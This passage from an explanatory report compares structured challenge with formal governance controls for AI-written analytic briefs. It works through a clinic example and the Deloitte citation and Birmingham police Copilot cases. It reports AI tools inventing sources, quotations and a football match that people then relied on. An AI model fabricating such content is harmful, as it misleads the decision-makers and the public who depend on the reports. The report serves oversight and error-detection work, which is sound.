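> Which record did you open, or who did you ask? What did you find? What did you change in the brief, or why did you change nothing?

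An entry such as "Reminders are standard practice, so no change" would fail the first question. A useful entry might read: "Asked both receptionists. Since March they haven't counted same-day cancellations as missed. Removed 'because' from the summary and postponed the renewal until we recount February and April." If nobody has opened a record or asked anyone, the finding is still unresolved, and the manager shouldn't sign a brief that depends on it.

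## Which errors are caught and which are missed

The clinic's form is useful only if a reviewer has raised the right finding, which is more likely for some kinds of error than others. Official documents on two failures, one in Australia and one in England, are detailed enough to trace individual errors and work out which question would have exposed them.

### Sources that do not exist

A reviewer has to look up a source and find the passage that supports the sentence citing it to catch a fabrication or misattribution. Nobody checked every footnote this way in a report that the consulting firm Deloitte wrote for Australia's Department of Employment and Workplace Relations. The department had hired Deloitte in December 2024 to review an IT system that automatically penalises job seekers who don't meet their obligations.

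The final report is dated 4 July 2025. In a letter that September, Deloitte (2025) said its team had used AI tools for two publishing tasks at the end of the project. The team gave a model a summary of a court case to shorten, and gave a model the complete source list and draft citations to finish according to a style guide.

On 22 August a journalist sent the department a list of errors, which Rishniw (2025), a deputy secretary there, forwarded to Deloitte. Deloitte's report cited two books that the law professor Lisa Burton Crawford never wrote and an article by Carolyn Adams that doesn't appear to exist. It also cited a real article by Terry Carney under the wrong title. According to the journalist, the report used this article to justify a point about modular system design, although Carney was arguing against "excessive restricted conditionality" in social security. Searching a library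 catalogue would have exposed the missing works, but a reviewer would have had to read Carney's article to notice its misuse.

Five days later the journalist sent more questions, which appear in correspondence released by the Department of Employment and Workplace Relations (2025). The report attributed a quotation to a judge, citing paragraphs 25 and 26 of a court order. The order has no such paragraphs and does not contain the quoted words. Anyone who had asked to see paragraph 25 would have found the problem.

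On 1 July, before delivery, a member of the department's staff who had looked at the footnotes sent Deloitte a list of 12 formatting problems, including nine broken links. Three led to a "page not found" error, and the other six had a stray space in the address. Nothing in the correspondence connects these links to the invented works, and the footnote for one of Crawford's supposed books has no link to test. That footnote does give page numbers, so asking which page was cited wouldn't have helped either, and a reviewer would have had to ask for a copy of the page.

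The department later checked the references one by one. Its list has 45 entries for the first 44 footnotes, and staff marked 13 of them for further review. They couldn't find four of these sources. Others had the wrong author, date or parliamentary committee. But the list has no column for whether a source supports the sentence that cites it, so a misused article with a correct title could still pass as accurate.

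Someone who knows the field can find errors much faster. Christopher Rudge, who researches welfare law at the University of Sydney, spotted the first invented book from its title, because he had never heard of it and it sounded preposterous. According to Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors*, he found up to 20 errors. A different expert might have recognised different ones, because this kind of check is limited by what the reader knows.

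A reviewer without expertise or library access can still ask which references in the final version are missing from the team's source list. Deloitte's team had given the model that list, so comparing it with the finished footnotes would have exposed any work the model had added, provided the list itself was sound. In Hindustan Times' *Deloitte to repay Albanese government after using AI in $440,000 report*, Rudge points out that the corrected version replaced single invented references with five or more real ones. He takes this as a sign that the claims were never based on any particular source. The team could instead have read several sources and cited one, but his inference is a good reason to ask authors what they read before they wrote the sentence.

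The errors entered the report during formatting, after the analysis was finished, so even an excellent challenge to an earlier draft would have missed them. The clinic should check sources in the version that the manager will sign.

Deloitte explained in its September letter that staff had reviewed the AI output before using it and corrected some errors but not all. In *Apology* (2025), however, its chief executive accepts that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed". The firm agreed to repay the final instalment of its fee, A$97,587. The Department of Employment and Workplace Relations' *Targeted Compliance Framework Assurance Review* (2025) web page records a second round of corrections in February 2026, so the first round may not have caught everything. Both Deloitte and the department maintain that the errors didn't affect the recommendations. That may be true,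 because a false footnote leaves a claim unsupported but doesn't show that it is wrong.

### Facts that nobody compared with the record

In Song's experiment, the models found between 35% and 58% of the planted factual errors. The police assessment of a football match in Birmingham contains a real example of what they might miss.

On 16 October 2025 a safety advisory group at Birmingham City Council decided that supporters of the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv could not attend a match at Aston Villa on 6 November. West Midlands Police had recommended the ban, largely because of disorder around the club's match against Ajax in Amsterdam a year earlier. In a longer report for another meeting on 24 October, the force wrote that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs played no such match.

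Sir Andy Cooke, the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, identified eight inaccuracies in that report. His letter, *Inspection of police forces’ contributions to safety advisory groups* (2026), gives preliminary views. The table compares six of the claims with his findings.

| Claim in the police report | What the inspectorate found |
|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match |
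| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam match | Dutch commanders gave the number as 1,200, and the force's own records had about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into the river | Somebody threw one Maccabi supporter into a canal |
| Fans seriously assaulted Muslim taxi drivers | An official report mentions one alleged assault on one driver |
| Fans tore down Palestinian flags | Official reports record three incidents involving flags |
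| Several officers suffered injuries | One officer lost some hearing |

One police interviewee told the inspectors that the West Ham match came from a search with Microsoft Copilot, an AI assistant. The chief constable, Craig Guildford, had told them that the force didn't use AI for the report. He had also told Members of Parliament that the mistake came from "social media scraping", and later that it came from a Google search. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) records that he then wrote to confirm that Copilot was the source.

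The invented match can't have caused the ban, because it appeared in a report written after the decision. But the Committee found that a police letter of 10 October, six days before the decision, contained questionable claims about Amsterdam, some of them from an AI search.

Asking "Where is the result of the West Ham match?" would have exposed that error, because the result would not have been in any fixture list. For the canal claim, a reviewer could have asked "Which line of the Dutch report describes this?" The force had already assessed the official Dutch reports, and they contradicted the claim. A reviewer who read only the police report would have had little reason to doubt either claim.

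The advisory group's request for more justification made things worse. On 9 October its chair asked for a "slightly more clear rationale", and the police replied with the letter containing the questionable claims. The Home Affairs Committee concludes that the police had the opportunity to harden their evidence until it included false claims. A request for better reasons can produce more reasons of the same quality, whether a person or a model writes them, so the group needed to ask for the records.

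Questioning can't recover a record that somebody has thrown away. An officer spoke to Dutch police by video on 1 October, took handwritten notes, wrote an email from them and then threw the notes away. Nobody recorded the call, and Cooke couldn't establish exactly what the Dutch police had said. If one of the clinic's receptionists explains the recording rule over the phone, the manager should write down her words and keep the note.

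These errors also don't show whether the match was dangerous. The Committee accepted that the risk was real and that the police had identified it from genuine intelligence. A reviewer who finds eight errors has shown that the report is unreliable, but someone still has to work out which parts of its conclusion are still supported.

### Contradictions and calculations

A reviewer can find internal contradictions without consulting any sources, but some are still missed. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks compensation from Deloitte over errors*, which summarises a Guardian investigation, describes another Deloitte report, on merging three universities. For one merger, the report listed costs of $514 million up to the first day and $145 million over the next five years, but gave the total as $399 million instead of $659 million. For another, it listed costs of $396 million and $116 million, but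 gave the total as $823 million instead of $512 million.

Deloitte had used AI to gather research, summarise it and proofread the text, but that doesn't show that a model made the arithmetic errors. A large contradiction still reached the client, although a ten-second check on a calculator would have shown that either total was wrong.

Models are also unreliable at finding contradictions. Song's reviewers found only 33% to 53% of the planted ones. A spreadsheet or short program that adds up every table is a better check than a model reading the page, because it doesn't skip rows. A model can still help by listing every number that appears more than once, so that somebody can compare them.

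A contradiction shows that at least one figure is wrong, but not which one. The $399 million total could be a typing error and the two costs correct, or the total could be right and the costs wrong. The Western Australian government was told that the errors didn't affect the modelling, but a reviewer would need the original spreadsheet to confirm that.

If a script fails to exclude appointments the clinic cancelled, rerunning it will produce the same wrong rate of missed appointments. A safer check is to have a receptionist count the missed appointments by hand in a sample of 50 from the booking records, then compare her count with the script's result for the same 50.

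### Bad inferences, hidden assumptions and missing evidence

A conclusion can be wrong even when every figure is right. A disconfirmation prompt is probably the best way to expose an inference that doesn't follow. The most encouraging result comes from *SoundnessBench*, where GPT-5.4 rejected nearly every proposal with severe planted flaws, but faults in real reports are often less obvious than those.

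The Birmingham case also shows how an analysis can neglect an alternative explanation. The Committee found that the Dutch police, the Mayor of Amsterdam and the Dutch justice inspectorate gave broadly the same account, in which some Maccabi fans first caused disorder and elements of the local community then responded with antisemitic violence. One would therefore expect disorder in Amsterdam both if the visiting fans were unusually dangerous and if they were likely to be attacked. The disorder does little to distinguish between these two explanations, so in ACH terms it has low diagnosticity.

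The fans' behaviour at other away matches would have been more informative. A disconfirmation prompt could have asked, "If these supporters are no more dangerous than others, what should their other recent matches look like?" Cooke notes that the force spoke only to Dutch police, and apparently not to police in places where the club had played more recently. He and the Committee blame confirmation bias. People were already biased when an AI tool supplied some of the material that fitted their view.

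A key assumptions check is the obvious choice for finding hidden assumptions, but there is little direct evidence on how many a model finds in a finished report. Zhong and colleagues tested how well models propose explanations, which is a different task.

Omissions are probably the most underrated problem, because nothing on the page looks wrong. None of Song's reviewers found more than 21% of the missing material. A reviewer's response to an omission should depend on whether anyone has the evidence.

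Sometimes the author has relevant evidence and leaves it out. In early September, West Midlands Police received intelligence that some people in local communities had called on others to "arm themselves" before the match. Yet the force's evidence to the advisory group concentrated on the risk from Maccabi fans. A reviewer could have found this omission by checking whether each important entry in the intelligence log appeared in the report. Most fact-checking starts with the claims in the report and traces them back to the sources, so it would miss an entry that the author ignored.

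At other times nobody has collected the evidence. The force didn't consult the local Jewish community before the decision, and the Committee thinks the force missed a chance to hear contrary views. Comparing documents would not supply those views. The question to ask here is "Who would disagree with this, and have we asked them?" At the clinic, that question would lead the manager to the patients who miss appointments despite getting a text.

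### Overconfidence, and facts mixed with judgments

Some overconfidence is visible in the wording, as when a report states a guess as a fact. The figure of 5,000 officers in Amsterdam was one such guess, which Guildford later described to MPs as a "professional assumption". Cooke similarly complained that the force had merged several sources to claim that more than 200 Maccabi fans had links to the Israeli armed forces, and had presented the result as fact.

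American intelligence agencies have a formal standard that a good analysis "properly distinguishes between underlying intelligence information and analysts’ assumptions and judgments" (quoted by the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard, 2024). Another standard requires an analysis of alternatives.

John Borek and Seth Marcotte used these standards to rate the output of Google's Gemini and Microsoft's Copilot, and compared the results with those of human analysts. They applied the rating scale of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the agencies and supported the work. According to the University of New Hampshire's *NSIA Scholarship in Action* (2026), the models struggled to describe the quality and credibility of sources, express uncertainty, and separate facts from assumptions and judgments. They scored highest on analysis of alternatives, on relevance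 and implications, and on clear, logical argument.

The university's summary gives no scores or model versions, so it is hard to say how big the differences were or whether newer models have improved. Still, the pattern is worrying, because a reader in a hurry will overrate a draft that argues well but handles its sources badly.

The high marks for alternatives also need careful interpretation. A rater can see whether a draft discusses other explanations and presents them clearly, but would have to know the answer to judge whether the true explanation is among them. A brief from the clinic's model could discuss a change in the weather and a quieter flu season, earn a good mark and still omit the new recording rule.

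A sensible response is to make the draft separate the three kinds of statement. The manager could ask:

> Copy each sentence of the brief into a table. Label it "record" if an entry in the files states it, "assumption" if the brief relies on it without evidence, and "judgment" if it is a conclusion. For each record, give the entry. For each judgment, list the records and assumptions it depends on.

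"The rate was 8% in June" would be labelled a record, "staff counted the same way all year" an assumption, and "the reminders caused the fall" a judgment. Nobody has tested this prompt, and judging by the ratings, models seem weak at this kind of labelling. The manager should at least check that every sentence labelled "record" has a real entry beside it.

To learn whether its model's stated probabilities are too high, the clinic has to keep the predictions and wait for the outcomes, because labels don't reveal this. Suppose the model makes 20 separate predictions over a year, each with 90% confidence, and 14 come true. If the 90% were accurate, about 18 should have come true. If the predictions were also independent, 14 or fewer would come true only about 1% of the time, so the manager could fairly conclude that the model is overconfident. A premortem gives a quicker but cruder warning of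 overconfidence.

### The seven kinds of error compared

The percentages in the table come from Song's experiment unless another source is listed. A dagger (†) marks a cell supported only by argument.

| Error | Best challenge | Evidence | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated or misattributed source | Open the source and produce the supporting page | The Australian department queried 13 of 45 references | A real source may not support the claim |
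| Factual error | Quote the record behind each fact | Models found 35% to 58% | Somebody may have destroyed the record |
| Internal contradiction | Recalculate totals and compare repeated figures † | Models found 33% to 53% | The check doesn't show which figure is wrong † |
| Inference that does not follow | Disconfirmation prompt † | GPT-5.4 approved only 1% of proposals with severe planted flaws (*SoundnessBench*) | Harsh prompts reject sound work |
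| Hidden assumption or neglected alternative | Key assumptions check, then ACH † | Mixed results when models propose explanations (Zhong and colleagues) | Some facts are known only to insiders † |
| Omission | Search the files for evidence the report ignores, and ask who would disagree † | Models found 14% to 21% | Nobody may have collected the evidence |
| Overconfidence | Premortem, then a log of predictions and outcomes † | A premortem lowered people's confidence in one plan | Outcomes can take months † |

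The detection rates come from one experiment with errors planted in software texts, so the clinic's own rates could be quite different. The order of error types, from most to least often caught, may be more useful than the rates themselves.

### What a flag or a clean result is worth

Even a fairly good challenge can give the manager mostly false alarms if most briefs contain no serious error. Suppose 10 of the clinic's 100 AI-written briefs have a serious error, and the challenge flags 60% of the faulty briefs and 30% of the sound ones. The manager would get 33 flagged briefs, 27 of which would be sound.

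The challenge flags 6 of the 10 faulty briefs and 27 of the 90 sound ones, so only 18% of its 33 flags are correct. Of the 67 briefs that pass, 4 are faulty, so a clean result lowers the chance that a brief has a serious error only from 10% to 6%.

The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Flags per 100 briefs | Share of flags that are right | Faulty briefs that pass | Chance of error after a clean result |
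|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 33 | 18% | 4 | 6% |
| The challenge flags 80% of faulty briefs | 35 | 23% | 2 | 3% |
| The challenge flags only 10% of sound briefs | 15 | 40% | 4 | 5% |
| Half of all briefs are faulty | 45 | 67% | 20 | 36% |

Reducing false alarms does the most to make a flag believable, but a clean result becomes more reassuring mainly when the challenge finds more of the faults. The last row shows that if a model gets half its briefs seriously wrong, more than a third of those that pass the challenge will still be faulty.

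A harsher prompt can make the flags worthless. Suppose it raises the share of sound briefs flagged from 30% to 60% without finding any more faulty ones. There are now 60 flagged briefs, and 6 of those briefs are faulty. That is 10%, the same as the share of faulty briefs overall, so the manager would do equally well by choosing briefs to check at random.

A reviewer can also be right that there is an error but misidentify it. *CRITICTOOL* (Huang, Fang and colleagues, 2025) tested 14 models on mistakes in the use of software tools, such as choosing the wrong tool or entering a wrong value. Qwen2.5-72B scored highest at noticing whether a step contained an error, with 86 out of 100, but only 53 at naming the kind of error. These models are old, and the task is very different from reviewing a report. Even so, a manager who finds that the stated fault in a flagged brief isn't real shouldn't assume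 that the rest is sound.

The 60% detection rate is an average across different kinds of error. Suppose that 5 of the 10 faulty briefs contain an error visible in the text, which the challenge catches 90% of the time, and 5 contain an error that depends on outside knowledge, which it catches 30% of the time. On average, the challenge will miss 0.5 of the visible errors and 3.5 of the others, so seven of every eight missed errors will be ones that rereading the brief won't reveal. If the challenge finds no errors in the brief about reminders, the manager's next ten minutes are better spent talking to the receptionists than writing another prompt.

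## How formal governance controls compare

Talking to the receptionists could save the clinic from a bad decision, but so far nothing requires the manager to do so. Governance controls can require it. They are the formal rules, roles and records that an organisation imposes on its use of AI, such as approval, validation, logging and audit. They also cover matters that a structured challenge ignores, such as whether the clinic had the right to give its booking records to a model, but most of them do not help determine whether the reminders caused the fall in missed appointments.

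### What the controls act on

Some controls apply to the AI tool itself. ODNI's *ICD 505 Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a directive from the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, requires each agency to have a process for approving an AI system for a given use, enter its models in a central registry, and keep testing them for unexpected changes in performance. Most of the directive doesn't apply to a free public chatbot that staff use on the same terms as everyone else. If a clinic's rules had a similar gap, the manager could avoid a careful approval process by opening a free account.

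The voluntary *AI Risk Management Framework* (2023) from NIST, the US standards agency, is meant for any organisation and divides the work into governing, mapping, measuring and managing risks. A 2024 companion profile for generative AI covers risks such as "confabulation", NIST's word for false content that a model states confidently. The clinic could use the profile to decide what to test before it approves a model. A model that passed would be a safer choice, but the brief could still be wrong.

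Other controls restrict what people do with an approved tool. The EU's AI Act places heavy duties on uses it classes as high-risk, in fields such as employment, education and access to essential services. The clinic's brief probably falls outside these, since it informs a budget decision and decides nothing about individual patients. A model that chose which patients to remove from the register might count as high-risk. *The AQuA Book* (2025), the UK Government Analysis Function's handbook for analysts, has teams assess how likely an error is, how much harm it would do and how heavily the decision depends on the analysis. The clinic's brief would rank high on the last of these, because it is the only evidence for renewing the reminders.

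Controls on people cover training and the assignment of oversight. Article 14 of the AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk systems to design them so that people can oversee them properly. The original wording, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, covers understanding the system's limits, detecting anomalies, interpreting the output correctly and staying aware of automation bias. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, oversight should be proportional to the system's risks, autonomy and context of use.

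*Automation bias in the AI Act* criticises the awareness duty as hard to enforce. It also argues that the law focuses on suppliers and neglects two causes of overreliance, a system's design and the setting in which people use it. Tao and colleagues' experiment supports the criticism, because many students accepted flawed suggestions despite seeing a notice that AI makes mistakes. Training duties have a similar weakness. The AI Act's rule on AI literacy is now an "obligation of means", according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). An organisation must take steps to train people, but it doesn't have to show that they can recognise a bad brief.

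Controls on the output include independent validation, sign-off and disclosure. The AQuA Book defines four roles. A commissioner requests the analysis and accepts it, an analyst does the work, an assurer checks it, and an approver confirms that the checking was adequate. On a quick job one person may hold several roles, but the analyst can never also be the assurer.

Each role needs a person accountable for it, so a language model can't fill one alone. At the clinic, the manager who wrote the prompts is the analyst. If the manager uses a second model to check the brief, the analyst is still checking their own work, so the clinic needs someone else, perhaps the deputy manager, as assurer.

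The AQuA Book also distinguishes verification, which checks that an analysis is free of errors and meets its specification, from validation, which checks that it is fit for its purpose. Validation is the formal control closest to a structured challenge. The clinic's brief could pass verification with a correct 8% figure but fail validation, because one before-and-after comparison can't show whether reminders are worth buying.

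The US intelligence agencies write parts of a challenge into their rules for finished reports. Under ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (ICD 203, 2015), analysts should state any assumption that an argument depends on, explain what follows if it is wrong, and name signs that would change their judgment. The standards also fix the vocabulary for probability, where "likely" means 55% to 80% and the strongest term, "almost certain", means 95% to 99%. A claim in a brief that reminders would "certainly" keep the rate at 8% would have to be reworded.

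Disclosure is a weaker control. ICD 505 requires agencies to tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Federal News Network reports that a standard from December 2024 also covers how analysts cite AI services. If the clinic's brief carried such a notice, the manager's colleagues would know to be careful, but they wouldn't know to check the word "because".

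The remaining controls concern record-keeping. The AQuA Book describes an assumptions log that lists each assumption, its reliability and likely effect, when and why it was made, and who signed it off. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, makes such records part of a management system that an outside body can certify, though the certificate doesn't cover the quality of any particular brief.

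Records also let organisations learn from failures. After the UK's Department for Education made an error in school funding allocations for 2024–25, it investigated why its quality checks had missed the error and published an independent review.

### Which versions are in force

Several of the dates in these texts changed in 2026. The EU's high-risk duties were due to start on 2 August, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. Article 14 is law, but its duties don't apply yet.

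ICD 505 is in a more awkward position because its risk rules have to incorporate practices from NSM-25, a 2024 presidential memorandum. In June 2026 the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded NSM-25 and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days, after which agencies must update their own rules. An archived copy of ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives* from 30 July still lists ICD 505. At that point, its accountability and audit rules remained, but part of its risk framework depended on the rescinded memorandum.

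The new memorandum is also meant to speed up adoption and remove "undue bureaucracy", although it keeps agency heads and commanders accountable for lawful use. Some approval steps from 2024 may not survive.

Britain's current AQuA Book dates from June 2025 but still refers readers to the *Generative AI Framework*, which the government's *AI Playbook* had replaced in February 2025. The Playbook's principles include meaningful human control at the right stages, and one such stage is when a manager signs a brief.

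### Effective challenge in banks

The closest formal counterpart to a structured challenge comes from US bank supervision. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*, issued with two other regulators on 17 April 2026, describes "effective challenge" as critical analysis by experts who are independent enough to stay objective and have the standing to get a model changed.

Few people or models at the clinic would meet all of these conditions.

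| Possible challenger | Expertise | Independence | Standing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model that wrote the brief | Can check the text and the sums | None | None |
| Another developer's model | Can check the text and the sums | Partial, because models share errors | None |
| A receptionist | Knows how staff count missed appointments | Partial, because she does the counting | Little |
| The partner who controls the budget | Needs help with the records | Good, unless the reminders were the partner's idea | Can refuse to pay |

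The clinic therefore has to combine them. The model can find the questions and the receptionist can answer some of them, but only the partner can stop the renewal.

The 2026 guidance replaced the SR 11-7 letter, which had governed the subject since 2011. A footnote excludes generative and agentic AI because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". The OCC, one of the other two regulators, repeats the exclusion in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) and announces a request for information about banks' use of such systems. A bank is still responsible for choosing suitable controls for tools outside the guidance, but the guidance does not require it to apply effective challenge to an AI-written credit report.

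The clinic should borrow from the guidance cautiously, because the guidance defines a model as a quantitative method that turns data into numerical estimates. Banks use such a model repeatedly and can compare its predictions with what happens. If a model predicts that 2% of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 300 default instead of about 200, the model has a problem, provided that no recession or other shared cause affected many borrowers at once. The clinic's language model makes a new kind of claim in each brief, and nobody will see what would have happened to this year's patients without reminders. Approving the model once is therefore not enough, and the clinic has to challenge each brief.

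The AQuA Book requires the assurer to be separate from the analyst. The Federal Reserve's guidance is more flexible about independence, because it treats the quality of validation as depending on the rigour of the review rather than on the bank's organisation chart. The British rule is easier to audit, but a separate assurer who knows nothing about appointments could be less useful than a well-informed colleague. The clinic can require separation and still choose an assurer who understands appointments.

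Internal auditors examine whether the bank's model-risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow them, but they generally don't repeat the validation. The clinic's auditor might ask why nobody answered the question about recording rules, but wouldn't ask whether reminders work.

If a bank urgently needs a model that nobody has validated, the guidance also allows the bank to use it with limits or closer monitoring. The clinic's manager, who has until Friday, could similarly renew the reminders for one month while somebody recounts the appointments.

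### The clinic's brief under both systems

Suppose the clinic has approved the model, listed it in an inventory and classed briefs about appointment numbers as a permitted use. The manager has taken the training. The brief is labelled as AI-written, the system has saved the prompts, and the deputy has signed. An auditor will find all of these items in place, but the brief will still contain the claim that reminders caused the fall.

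The deputy could have noticed the problem. But a signature can mean that the deputy recalculated the rate, spoke to both receptionists and found no other change in March, or only that the form is complete. Unless the rule specifies what the deputy has to do, the record looks the same in both cases.

Now suppose the clinic has no formal controls but runs the challenge well. The receptionists explain the new recording rule, and the manager removes the causal claim. But the manager had pasted the full booking records, including names and reasons for visits, into a personal account that the clinic never approved. Questions about the brief would not reveal this, because the data can be accurate whether or not the clinic had permission to share it.

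The challenge may make the privacy problem worse, because asking another developer's model for a second review sends the same records to a second company. The manager can avoid much of this problem by giving both models only monthly counts for patients with and without a mobile number, which are enough for the main comparison. When a check needs individual entries, a member of staff can look at them. Somebody responsible for data protection still has to decide what the clinic may send.

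### How the two approaches differ

| | Formal governance controls | Structured challenge |
|---|---|---|
| When it acts | Approval and training before drafting, sign-off before use, audit afterwards | Between the draft and the acceptance decision |
| Errors it can see | Unapproved tools, improper use of data, missing checks or notices | Contradictions, weak inferences, hidden assumptions, facts that don't match the record |
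| Who answers for the result | A named person in each role | Nobody, unless a rule names someone |
| Independence | A rule can require it | Depends on the reviewer |
| Cost | Mostly at the start, spread over many briefs | Mostly the same again for each brief |
| Evidence of effect | Mainly experience and individual cases | Experiments with mixed results, few of them on finished reports |
| How it becomes a ritual | People sign without reading | Reviewers list general caveats and change nothing |

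Formal governance controls sometimes overlap with structured challenge. Independent validation can test the content of a brief, and ICD 203 makes analysis of alternatives a formal standard.

The time governance controls take per brief depends on how many briefs the clinic produces. Suppose it takes 40 hours to approve a model and set up the records, and the clinic writes 100 briefs a year. That is 24 minutes per brief in the first year. If each challenge takes 75 minutes, as GiveWell's process did for each research area, challenging every brief would take 125 hours a year, while challenging only the 20 that matter most would take 25. Governance controls can therefore save more time than they take just by reliably identifying those 20.

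The evidence for formal controls is hard to compare with the experiments on challenge. The Federal Reserve bases its revision on supervisory experience and industry feedback, and the Government Analysis Function revised its book partly in response to users. Such experience is useful, especially for learning which rules people can follow, but it doesn't measure how many errors a control prevents. Public failures don't measure this either, because they show cases where a control broke down or someone ignored it, and there is no public inquiry when an assurer stops a faulty report.

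Either approach can become a formality. An opinion piece, The Cipher Brief's *Case for Analytic Tradecraft Reform*, warns that intelligence analysis standards risk becoming a "performative, backward-looking bureaucratic exercise". Many of those standards began as ways to make analysts question themselves, but once a manager has to tick "alternatives considered", an analyst can satisfy the rule with two weak alternatives that nobody believes.

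The clinic can watch for this by counting the changes reviewers make. If reviewers challenge 100 briefs and change nothing, either the briefs needed no changes or the reviewers have stopped challenging them. The same applies to an approver who never refuses. These counts don't work as targets, though, because a reviewer who has to show five changes will make trivial ones.

### Why neither is enough alone

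The best argument for formal controls is that they still work when people are busy. A manager who has to get a second signature can't skip it just because the brief looks convincing. Everyone follows the same rule, and if something goes wrong, the clinic knows who accepted the brief. By contrast, proposals in the 1970s for a devil's advocate in US intelligence left someone to decide when to appoint one, and none of the proposals led to a standing role.

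Formal controls also let a named person take action against the author, which a list of good questions does not. For example, Deloitte repaid part of its fee to the Australian government after errors in its report came to light.

Enforcement of these controls is limited. Banks don't face supervisory criticism for not following the US guidance, although regulators can still act on unsafe practices or broken laws. NIST's framework is voluntary, Article 14's duties won't apply for more than a year, and ICD 505 lets agencies waive minimum risk practices if they report the waiver within three days. The clinic can set stricter rules for itself, but the partners would have to enforce them.

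The case for challenge is that somebody has to test the brief's claims. Approval, training and logging can all improve the conditions in which people work without anyone asking whether patients who received no texts also stopped missing appointments. A challenger asks that directly. Challenge can also help when the formal rules don't yet cover a new kind of tool, as with the bank guidance.

Which approach deserves more effort depends on how an organisation tends to fail. Deloitte had processes for review and oversight, but by its own account staff didn't follow them. A stronger obligation to check might have helped. In Birmingham, the advisory group asked the police for a better rationale and received more false claims. Another approval stage would have added little unless someone in it had asked for the Dutch records. The clinic should start with a rule requiring checks if its managers rarely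 check anything, or with better questions if they check diligently but accept plausible explanations.

### Pfaff's proposals

Debora Pfaff's June 2026 article in the CIA's journal calls for both. She argues that current intelligence policy doesn't explain how to validate judgments that come from a machine, audit AI's influence on analysis or keep analysts from losing their skills. She makes five proposals:

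1. Analysts should separate AI's contributions from their own and describe the prompts they used.
2. Agencies should require ways to dissent, devil's advocacy, alternative analysis and structured techniques that keep human thinking central.
3. Analysts should combine several models with human judgment, so that the tools don't push everyone towards the same answer.
4. Agencies should train analysts to recognise fabrication, bias and overconfidence in AI output.
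5. Agencies should set up audit logs, validation steps and after-action reviews to examine when AI-derived judgments led to mistakes.

The first proposal would help a reviewer challenge an analysis more than an ordinary notice that AI was used. If the clinic's manager had typed "Write a brief showing how the reminders reduced missed appointments", a reviewer who saw that prompt would know why the brief offers no other explanation. The Cipher Brief also calls for traceable prompts and an explanation of why a model was chosen.

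But a prompt log may not capture the influence that worries Pfaff most. She argues that AI shapes how people frame a problem before they reach a conclusion. Perhaps the manager asked a model for ways to reduce missed appointments, and it suggested text reminders. Months later, the manager asks for a brief on whether the reminders worked. The log for the brief would start too late to show that the same model had proposed them. The clinic should record where the question came from as well as the prompts that produced the answer.

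Her proposal to use several models needs a similar adjustment. Models from different companies share many errors, so agreement among them isn't a substitute for human dissent. The Cipher Brief more optimistically predicts that AI will test competing hypotheses at scale. AI may well make this testing easier, but the results on ACH and on libraries of techniques give little reason to expect that more testing alone will produce more accurate conclusions.

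After-action reviews are the best part of the fifth proposal, if they examine the reasoning as well as the outcome. As in the premortem, a rate that stays at 8% wouldn't prove that the brief was right. Pfaff offers her proposals as suggestions and doesn't test them, so an agency that adopts them should measure whether they change any assessments.

### Joining the two

The clinic can start by letting the stakes decide how deep a challenge goes. The AQuA Book's main principle is that checking should be proportionate to the risk and complexity of the work. Here is one way to apply it:

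| Question for the brief | Challenge | Who accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Which weekday is busiest? | A colleague recalculates the figures | The manager |
| Should a receptionist work mornings for a month? | Also a disconfirmation prompt, and a conversation with the receptionists | The manager, once the deputy agrees |
| Should the clinic pay for another year of reminders? | Also a key assumptions check, an opposing case and a review by another developer's model | The partner who controls the budget |

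Even the first row includes a second person, following the AQuA Book's rule on separate roles. The second row has a light challenge because the clinic can easily reverse the decision.

Someone should assign the level before the model writes anything, because a manager who has already read a persuasive draft has a reason to call the decision minor. The level should also rise if the analysis is later put to a more important use. A brief about the busiest weekday might begin as background and become the main argument for closing on Fridays, though nobody has checked it for that purpose.

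Next, the challenge has to leave a record that another person can use. The form for individual findings already asks what someone checked and what changed. An assumptions log adds what is at stake and who is responsible. One entry might read:

> The analysis assumes that staff counted missed appointments the same way all year. If they didn't, that could explain the whole fall from 12% to 8%. Both receptionists say the assumption has been false since March. The deputy will recount February and April using one definition, and the causal claim will stay out of the brief until then.

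This entry takes a few minutes to write, and the partner can understand it without reading the full exchange with the model. The clinic should also keep the exchange in an approved system, because a later reviewer may need to see whether someone suggested the answer to the model.

Finally, someone independent needs the power to block acceptance. A vague power to object would leave the partner arguing with the manager about whether the brief seems convincing, so the rule should refer to the log:

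> The partner doesn't release the money while the log has an open finding that could change the decision. To close a finding, someone must name the record they opened or the person they asked. If the texts would otherwise stop, the partner may pay for one month but must write down which findings remain open.

The manager can still disagree with a critic. To close a false alarm, the manager only has to enter the record that refutes it.

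A receptionist also needs a way to report a problem if the manager doesn't want to hear it. Under ICD 203, an official called an analytic ombuds hears confidential complaints about bias or poor reasoning. Analysts normally try their own agency's procedures first, but can go straight to the ombuds if they think those procedures won't protect their confidentiality. A small clinic could tell staff which partner to approach.

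Someone should then audit a sample of the challenges. The UK's tax authority, HMRC, has a small team that independently reviews analysis from across the department, including some of its most important models. Suppose the clinic's auditor picks 10 of the year's 100 challenges at random, phones the people named and opens the records cited. If staff invented the checks in 10 of the 100, the auditor has about a 67% chance of picking at least one invented check. A sample of 20 would raise this to about 90%.

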